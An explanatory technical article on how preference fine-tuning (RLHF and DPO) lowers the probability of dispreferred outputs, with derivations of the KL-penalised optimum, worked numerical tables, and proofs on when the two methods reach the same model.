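# How preference-based fine-tuning lowers the probability of dispreferred outputs

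## What it means to make an output less likely

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, in which the model learns from judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful and less likely to produce rude, false or dangerous text. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Both should make better responses more probable and worse ones less probable. How well they do this, and whether they produce similar models, depends partly on what "less probable" means, because a response can become less probable in one sense but not in another.

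### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write a response, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

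π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its action is a response.

Products like this shrink very fast. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and give this response a log-probability of about −69.3. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values nearer zero mean more likely responses. A drop of 2.3 divides the probability by about ten, whatever its starting value. A drop of 10 makes a response about 22,000 times less likely, but this has no practical effect if the response started at 10⁻³¹, because the model would almost certainly never have produced it.

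The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training can only redistribute probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an update lowers the score of the first until its probability is 0.2. If nothing else changes, the other two share the freed 0.4 in proportion to their original probabilities, and end at 0.6 and 0.2. But in real training, an update changes parameters that all tokens and prompts share, so the freed probability can go elsewhere, possibly to a response worse than the one that lost it.

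The most direct way to lower a probability is to write a loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) that penalises it. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models repeating themselves. When their model always took the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Ordinary training minimises −log p for the correct token. They added a second term, −log(1 − p), for tokens that would repeat earlier text. This penalty is about 2.3 when an unwanted token has a probability of 0.9, and nearly zero when the probability is 0.01, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. They also showed that, with equal weight on the two terms, an update raises the probability of every other token when the unwanted one has a probability above one half. Below one half,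 the update raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the rest.

Unlikelihood training needs a list of what to penalise. A program can make that list for repetition, but it's much harder to see how anyone would write one for condescension or bad medical advice.

### Preference pairs and the usual pipeline

People can often tell which of two things is better without being able to specify what they want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Human contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the policy to earn a high predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip.

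With language models, people compare responses instead of clips. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation due the next day. One response tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and choosing one or two points that the audience should remember. If a labeller picks the warmer answer, the prompt and the two responses form a preference pair, with the warm answer as the preferred (or "chosen") response and the blunt one as the dispreferred (or "rejected") response. The label records only which of the two the labeller preferred, not whether the blunt answer is bad, how much better the warm one is, or anything about the other responses the model might have written.

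Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the pipeline that later work treats as standard. They built OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to imitate responses that people wrote, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A second model learned from these pairs to give any response a single number, its reward. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the pairs contain a good deal of noise.
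3. Reinforcement learning. On a further 31,000 prompts the SFT model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The step from pairs to a single number needs an assumption about how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

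P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance that the person will prefer the higher-reward output is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. Adding 5 to every reward would change no prediction, because only the difference between rewards matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula also underestimates how often people make mistakes when the choice is obvious, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random.

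In the third step there is a further ingredient. The reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will drift into text where the score is wrong. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

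KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y | x) × ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

A large β holds the policy close to the reference model and a small β lets it go further.

Suppose that only the two answers about the presentation are possible. The reference model gives the warm one a probability of 0.9 and the blunt one 0.1, and training moves the policy to 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.1), or about 0.071. Swapping the two models gives 0.144, so their order matters. As the policy's probability for the blunt answer goes to zero, the divergence rises only to 0.105. The penalty for removing a response that the reference model sometimes gives is finite, and it is small if the response is rare, whereas the penalty for adding a response that the reference model never gives is infinite. The KL penalty therefore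 allows training to eliminate outputs, although people sometimes describe it as a rule against doing so.

A real model has too many possible responses to sum over. Instead, for each response the policy generates, the training program computes the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, then subtracts β times that difference from the reward.

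*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the same KL-penalised objective and Bradley-Terry assumption, but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Its loss compares the log-probabilities of the two responses, each taken relative to the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate responses during training.

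Either method is now usually one of several stages of post-training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes the others as including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and, in many recent models, a last stage that merges several specialist models into one. A released model's final probabilities therefore depend on much more than its preference training.

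### Where the training responses come from

PPO acts on responses the policy generates during training. DPO in its original form acts on two fixed responses per prompt, which may come from any source. This difference matters as much as the difference between the two losses.

On-policy data are responses sampled from the policy, and off-policy data are responses from any other source, such as a person, a different model or an older version of the same model. Papers differ in how strictly they define these terms. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a strict definition, under which responses sampled from the model before training become off-policy once the model changes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use a looser one, under which pairs are on-policy if the model generated both responses and off-policy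 if they come from a static dataset. In the standard DPO procedure, the reference model generates both responses before training starts, so the data are on-policy under the looser definition and almost entirely off-policy under the strict one.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the probabilities that starting models gave to their own responses and to the responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On 2,000 prompts from the dataset, every starting model in the study gave higher probability to its own responses. A dispreferred response from some other model may therefore be so improbable at the start that lowering its probability further changes nothing a user could notice, except through side effects on related text.

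When the model that generated a public dataset's responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

The other distinction is how often the model that generates the training responses is refreshed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this with s, the number of updates between refreshes. Online training has s = 1, so the latest model generates new responses at every step. Offline training never refreshes the model, so s is infinite. Anything in between is semi-online, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100. DPO can run at any value of s. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a relative of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and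 scores each against the group's average. They kept it at s = 1 because its theory is unclear for responses from an older version of the model.

PPO can train on slightly stale responses, so even "online" runs vary in how fresh their responses are. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) varied the staleness on a synthetic task by changing how many responses PPO collected before training on them in batches of 64. Performance was better when the responses were fresher.

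So an algorithm's name doesn't determine the regime. An experiment comparing ordinary DPO with ordinary PPO changes both the loss and the source of the data, so either could explain a difference in the results.

### Three things that "suppression" can mean

Suppose that someone reports that preference training suppressed a harmful output. The claim could be about a string, a behaviour or a comparison.

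A string becomes less likely when the model gives that exact sequence of tokens a lower log-probability. This is easy to measure, since anyone with access to the model's probabilities can feed in the response and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. But the measurement leaves out other strings that mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" itself fell, on average from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. Some of that probability went to other ways of saying the same thing, including "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front.

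Making an unwanted output less likely may barely change the chance that the model conveys the same content. If a model can give a dangerous instruction in a thousand phrasings, each with a probability of 0.0001, the chance of getting the instruction is 10%. Making one phrasing a million times less likely lowers that chance only to about 9.99%.

A claim about behaviour concerns the summed probability of every response that counts as, say, toxic or made up. Users care mostly about this total. It is impossible to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling responses and having people or classifiers count the ones that qualify. Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Such figures don't give the log-probability of any particular string, and they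 are unreliable for rare behaviours. If a thousand samples contain no instance of a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean many instances in a widely used product.

The comparative claim is that the dispreferred response has become less likely relative to a better one. The margin measures this as the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. DPO trains the model to increase this margin, which can grow even when the dispreferred response does not become less likely. Suppose the preferred response starts at a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one at −42, a margin of 2. One training run ends with them at −50 and −60, and another at −30 and −40. Both runs end with a margin of 10 and therefore the same DPO loss, but in the second run the dispreferred response has become about seven times more likely than it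 was.

A large margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses doesn't guarantee good behaviour. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable while the preference loss improves.

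How much a token's rank matters also depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. If the program always picks the most likely token, a token with a probability of 0.4 never appears when another has 0.5, and a small change that reverses their order changes which one is picked every time. If it samples in proportion to probability, the token with 0.4 appears 40% of the time, and the same small change only modestly affects how often it appears.

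## The shared objective and how far it lowers a dispreferred output

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, which has an exact solution. That solution gives the probability each response would have if training worked perfectly, so it shows how far the objective itself lowers the probability of a dispreferred response, regardless of whether an algorithm reaches that solution.

### The objective and its optimum

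For a given prompt, the objective is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The sum runs over all responses y, and training maximises the average of J over prompts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the objective to 2005 and 2007 work on optimal control, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019.

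If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, each prompt would be a separate problem. Rafailov and colleagues solve it by rewriting J as a distance from a target:

1. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }.
2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Call their sum Z, and divide each of them by it. The result is a probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the bracket becomes ln[π(y)/π*(y)] − ln Z.
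4. Averaging over the policy's responses gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum, and its score is β ln Z.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity (2026)* derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, which makes it easier to see that, at the optimum, the reward minus β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every response. If this value were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise J.

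### A worked example

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. The reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.05, the dispreferred one 0.20 and the third 0.75. Their rewards are 1, −1 and 0. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the first probability by e, divides the second by e and leaves the third unchanged, which gives 0.136, 0.074 and 0.75. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.96, gives the second row of the table.

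| | Preferred (reward 1) | Dispreferred (reward −1) | Third (reward 0) | β ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | |
| β = 1 | 0.142 | 0.077 | 0.782 | −0.04 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.024 | 0.654 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.9993 | 0.000000008 | 0.0007 | 0.70 |

The rewards are the same in every row. At β = 1 the dispreferred response loses a little over half its probability, and at β = 0.1 its probability falls to about 8 in a billion. Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The value of β is therefore little guide to the strength of the penalty unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

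No finite reward brings a probability to zero, because exp(r/β) is always positive. This holds even though the KL penalty for removing a response is finite. In the example, dropping the dispreferred response and rescaling the other two adds a penalty of only 0.22β. But the penalty's slope becomes infinitely steep as the probability approaches zero, so restoring a small enough probability always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward, and removing the response completely is never optimal. *ARMOR (2026)* adds that a policy can also drop valid outputs with little penalty, and so collapse onto a few responses.

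Whether the remainder matters depends on how often people use the model. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk for a system that answers billions of queries. At 8 in a billion, a billion runs of the example prompt would still produce about eight dispreferred responses. (They write the penalty's coefficient as 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.)

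### Which responses should fall

The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so a response should lose probability if its reward r(y) is below β ln Z and gain probability if it is above.

The threshold depends on β and on all the responses to the prompt. It approaches the reference model's average reward (−0.15 in the example) as β grows, and the highest available reward (1) as β shrinks towards 0. The third response has a reward of 0 at every β, but its probability is higher than under the reference model at β = 1 (0.782) and lower at β = 0.5 (0.654).

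A preference label alone therefore doesn't determine whether a response's probability should rise or fall. The third response should become more likely at β = 1 even if it loses a comparison with the preferred response, and less likely at β = 0.5 even if it wins a comparison with the dispreferred one.

The second case is probably common in real training, because many unsampled responses may be better than the winner. With a small β, the threshold is close to the best reward available, and most winners in a dataset could fall below it. So a drop in the log-probability of preferred responses during training isn't by itself evidence that something has gone wrong. One also has to know where the probability went, since the optimum moves it only towards responses with higher rewards.

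### From the optimum to the DPO loss

RLHF approaches π* through reinforcement learning, whereas DPO uses the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

This is no use for computing a reward directly, since Z is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and the term β ln Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Write y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the dispreferred one and σ for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). Then:

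P(y_w over y_l) = σ( β ln[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the average of:

L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

The numbers in the table match the algebra. At β = 0.5, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 1.86 and the dispreferred one's falls by 2.14. The difference between these changes is 4, and multiplying it by β gives 2, the gap between the two responses' rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 means that 88% of judgements go to the preferred response.

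Dropping Z loses no information about preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. They also prove that any reward function, up to such a constant, corresponds to exactly one policy through the expression β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. A policy trained with DPO is therefore also an implicit reward model.

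At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If 88% of labels favour the preferred response, the average loss can't go below about 0.365, which it reaches when the implied reward gap is 2. If every label favours the same response, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows, and no finite gap minimises it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against treating a single person's label as evidence of unanimity. One label is a noisy sample of what people prefer, and most datasets either have only one per pair or publish only the majority's choice. The proofs in the next section address whether minimising the DPO loss on such data leads to π*.

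### When the reference model favours the worse response

The optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it inherits the reference model's leanings. Chen and colleagues express this for a pair in terms of α, the share of people who prefer y_w:

π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

In the worked example, the reference model makes the dispreferred response four times as likely as the preferred one. With β = 1, the second factor is about 7.4, enough to reverse their order. With β = 2, it is only 2.7, so the dispreferred response is still more likely at the optimum, with a probability of 0.127 against 0.086 for the preferred one. The order changes at a β of about 1.44. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that, in general, the optimum makes the preferred response more likely only if the reward gap divided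 by β exceeds the reference model's log-probability advantage for the dispreferred one. They regard a wrong order as the correct trade-off between the reward and the penalty, not as a failure of RLHF.

Differences in length can make this condition hard to meet. If the preferred response has 20 more tokens than the other and each extra token has a probability of one half, it starts out about a million times less likely. Even with β = 0.1, it becomes the more likely response at the optimum only if more than 80% of people prefer it. Both responses may be so improbable that which one is more likely hardly affects what a user sees.

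Chen and colleagues estimated how often perfect training would rank the preferred response first, using pairs from the public Alpaca Farm dataset and a range of values for β. The estimates ran from 67% to 100% for Google's Gemma-7B-IT, with a median of 93%, and from 91% to 100% for Llama-2-7B-chat. These models are old, but the limit comes from the formula, so it applies to any reference model that starts with enough pairs in the wrong order.

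### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) noticed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. Their proof sets β to 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version for any β.

A policy trained to the optimum directly produces the distribution of outputs we would get by sampling from the reference model and keeping each output with probability exp(r/β). Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example keeps these probabilities from exceeding one and leaves the optimum unchanged. With β = 1, we would then keep every preferred output, 13.5% of dispreferred ones and 36.8% of the third kind. About 35% of all outputs would be kept, and 7.7% of those would be dispreferred, as in the table.

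On this reading, β sets how much the evidence counts. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which is like counting the same evidence twice. Two rounds of perfect training at β = 1, with the result of the first round as the reference model for the second, therefore give the same output probabilities as one round at β = 0.5. So a developer who keeps replacing the reference model is weakening the penalty, even if β never changes.

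Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities that the reference model gave them.

On this reading, lowering a response's probability to exactly zero requires a yes-or-no condition as the evidence, instead of a finite reward. If the condition is that a chatbot must never swear, the target gives probability zero to every response that contains a swear word and rescales the rest. Ruling out the dispreferred response in the worked example would give the other two probabilities of 0.0625 and 0.9375. Dymetman proves that with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones, π* approaches this filtered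 version of the reference model as β shrinks towards zero, but invalid outputs keep some probability at every positive β.

A real network may not be able to represent π* or the filtered model exactly. Since J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), the best available policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*, and it may differ considerably from the filtered model. Dymetman compares candidate policies over five outputs, three of which are valid. One candidate keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions but produces an invalid one 7% of the time. Another produces an invalid output only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is below about 0.064, the second has the higher J, although the first is much closer to the filtered model. Penalizing bad outputs heavily can therefore make a model's outputs much less varied.

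The Bayesian reading has limits as a description of practice. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. *Conditioning Predictive Models (2023)* adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. A run stopped early hasn't necessarily reached the posterior for any β.

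### Other penalties

The exponential in π* comes from the choice of KL divergence. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions through a function f of the ratio between their probabilities:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with f(1) = 0

Setting f(t) = t ln t gives the usual penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, solve the objective for other choices of f. Wherever the optimal probability is above zero, it satisfies:

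π*(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β )

Here f′ is the slope of f, (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f′, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the usual KL penalty, the inverse is an exponential, so λ factors out as the divisor Z. For most other penalties, λ stays inside the inverse.

The choice makes a large difference to the dispreferred response. Reversing the two arguments of the KL divergence gives f(t) = −ln t, and the multiplier becomes β/(λ − r(y)), which shrinks far more slowly than an exponential as the reward falls. The chi-squared penalty, f(t) = (t − 1)², gives a multiplier that falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. Applied to the worked example, where the dispreferred response starts at 0.20, the three formulas give:

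| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual one | 0.077 | 0.024 | 0.000000008 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π), reversed | 0.092 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Chi-squared | 0.115 | 0.030 | 0 |

The same β doesn't mean the same strength across penalties, so changes along each row are more informative than comparisons within a column. Under the reversed KL, a tenfold cut in β lowers the dispreferred response's probability only about ninefold. Under chi-squared, that probability is zero once β is below 0.425, even though the response's reward is only −1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the related point that the direction of the KL divergence determines the objective's family of target distributions. They caution against the usual intuition that one direction seeks a single peak and the other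 covers all of them.

DPO has to work backwards from probabilities to rewards. If a response has a probability of exactly zero under chi-squared, its reward could be any sufficiently low number, so DPO can't recover it from the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y). Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that, for smooth f, a DPO-style loss exists exactly when the slope of f goes to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. The same condition guarantees that every response keeps some probability at the optimum. Both directions of KL meet this condition, but chi-squared on its own doesn't.

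## Proofs about when RLHF and DPO end at the same model

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as training on preferences "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". This is provably true under ideal conditions, where the policy that minimises the DPO loss is π*, the optimum of the RLHF objective. Real training violates all of these conditions to some degree, and the consequences depend on which condition is violated.

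### The equivalence result

The theorem needs four conditions:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward r.
2. The labels are unlimited, so both possible labels for a pair occur in their true proportions. If 88% of people prefer A to B, 88% of the labels favour A and 12% favour B.
3. The comparisons cover every response the policy could give, and link each one to all the others, directly or through a chain of pairs.
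4. The policy can represent π*, the reward model can represent r, and training finds the exact minimum.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) both prove versions of this result. The proof for a single pair takes a few lines.

Let p be the share of people who prefer A to B, and let Δ be the reward gap r(A) − r(B). Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = σ(Δ). The DPO loss depends on the policy only through one number, the reward gap that the policy implies:

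h = β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

Each label for A contributes −ln σ(h) to the loss, and each label for B contributes −ln σ(−h). The average loss is therefore:

L(h) = −p ln σ(h) − (1 − p) ln σ(−h)

The slope of L is σ(h) − p. It is negative when h is small, positive when h is large, and always increasing, so L has exactly one minimum. The minimum lies where σ(h) = p, which means h = Δ. There, the policy's margin between A and B equals π*'s margin, which exceeds the reference model's by Δ/β.

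RLHF reaches the same model in two steps. First, the reward model is trained to minimise the same function L, with its own gap in place of h, so it learns Δ. Maximising the RLHF objective with that reward then gives π*.

One pair of responses determines only the ratio between their two probabilities. If comparisons link all the responses, they determine every ratio, and therefore the whole policy, because the probabilities must add up to one. The proof does not assume that most people prefer A, or that π* makes A more likely than B.

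### When each pair has only one label

When a pair has only one label, as in most datasets, its loss is the same as if everyone had agreed. In the proof, p is then 1 and the slope of the loss is σ(h) − 1. This is negative at every finite margin h, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

To bring the loss on one pair down to 0.01, h has to reach 4.6. With β = 0.1, the margin must then be 46 above the reference model's, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 10²⁰. A loss of 0.001 requires a margin 69 above the reference model's.

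Azar and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses it for the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. In the limit, a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives every dispreferred response a probability of zero and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data and almost none on the preferred ones. Changing β alters how fast training approaches such a policy but not which policies minimise the loss.

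In RLHF, a reward model trained on one label per pair can also keep lowering its loss by widening the reward gap, and an infinite gap gives the dispreferred response zero probability at any finite β. So one-sided labels don't make the two methods differ if both are trained to their exact minimum. Fisch and colleagues argue that the methods differ in practice because developers can regularise an explicit reward model before they train a policy on it. DPO has no separate stage for this.

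It is less clear how closely real training follows the theorem. Fisch and colleagues consider their setting fairly realistic, because models have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer labels. But a network doesn't have a separate parameter for each response. A label on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs, so conflicting labels limit each other's effect, and developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches zero. The theorem therefore shows which direction the loss pushes a policy, but not how far a given run will move it.

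Azar and colleagues' own remedy was identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, write it, in the notation used here, as:

L_IPO = ( ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )²

Even if every label favours the same response, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, 1/(2β) above the reference model's. With β = 0.1, the increase is 5. If a share p of the labels favours A, minimising the average loss raises the margin by (2p − 1)/(2β). With p = 0.88 and β = 0.5, the increase is 0.76, compared with 4 at the RLHF optimum.

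IPO therefore prevents runaway margins by training towards a different model. Hu and colleagues explain that its optimum maximises the chance that a response is preferred to one drawn from the reference model. That chance lies between 0 and 1, so the reward can't grow without limit. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, and that in Azar and colleagues' small synthetic experiment DPO was prone to overfitting, which IPO could avoid.

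As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, then fit the policy's implied reward gap between two responses to the reward model's gap with a squared error. The reward model's gap is finite if its outputs are. They prove that, on sufficiently diverse data, this method has the same solution as maximising the RLHF objective with that reward model.

A finite margin doesn't stop the policy from changing on prompts where it was already good. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that when a reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, improving it on the poor prompts with DPO, IPO or any of a wide family of similar losses also makes it worse on the good ones. These losses treat all prompts alike. The implied gap starts at zero on every prompt, and moving away from zero lowers the loss unless people are evenly split. But the RLHF optimum also moves away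 from the reference model on every prompt where rewards differ, so the result is more a criticism of what RLHF and these methods share than evidence of a difference between them.

### When the data leave out some responses

Suppose that, in the worked example from the previous section, people compare the preferred and dispreferred responses without limit but never judge the third. With β = 1, minimising the DPO loss requires only that the preferred response be 1.85 times as likely as the dispreferred one. Many policies meet this requirement:

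| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.693 |
| RLHF optimum π* | 0.142 | 0.077 | 0.782 | 0.365 |
| Little on the third response | 0.648 | 0.351 | 0.001 | 0.365 |
| Nearly all on the third response | 0.0065 | 0.0035 | 0.99 | 0.365 |

The last three policies all minimise the loss. In one of them, the dispreferred response is more likely than in the reference model, even though the labels are unlimited and in their true proportions. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove more generally that any minimiser of the DPO loss remains a minimiser if the probabilities of all the responses in the data are scaled up or down by a common factor and the remaining probability is distributed among the other responses in any way. Which of these policies a run reaches depends on the path of training.

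RLHF has the same gap in its data, because no label shows how good the third response is. But once the reward model assigns that response a reward, the RLHF objective has only one optimum. If the assigned reward is anywhere between −1 and 1, the dispreferred response ends with a probability between 0.033 and 0.152, below its starting value of 0.20. An error in the reward model still changes the result, but the KL penalty limits the size of the change.

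*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives the best-known example of DPO going wrong in this way. In it, the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses, y₁ and y₂, and zero to a third, y₃. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. If the policy assigns probability a to y₁ and b to y₂, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest whenever b is zero and a is positive.

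| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy that RLHF reaches | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RLHF can't give y₃ any probability, because π* multiplies the reference model's probability for y₃, which is zero. DPO can give it a probability of 0.9, because y₃ appears in no pair and so doesn't affect the loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by RLHF.

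The second half of this conclusion depends on the reference model giving y₃ a probability of exactly zero. A language model's softmax gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gives y₃ a probability of 0.0001. RLHF can then reach the policy with 0.9 on y₃ if the reward model scores y₃ above y₁ by 10.7β, which is only 1.07 when β is 0.1. More generally, if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability and the reward model can be any function, each minimiser of the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for some reward that fits the labels equally well. The two sets of policies are then the same.

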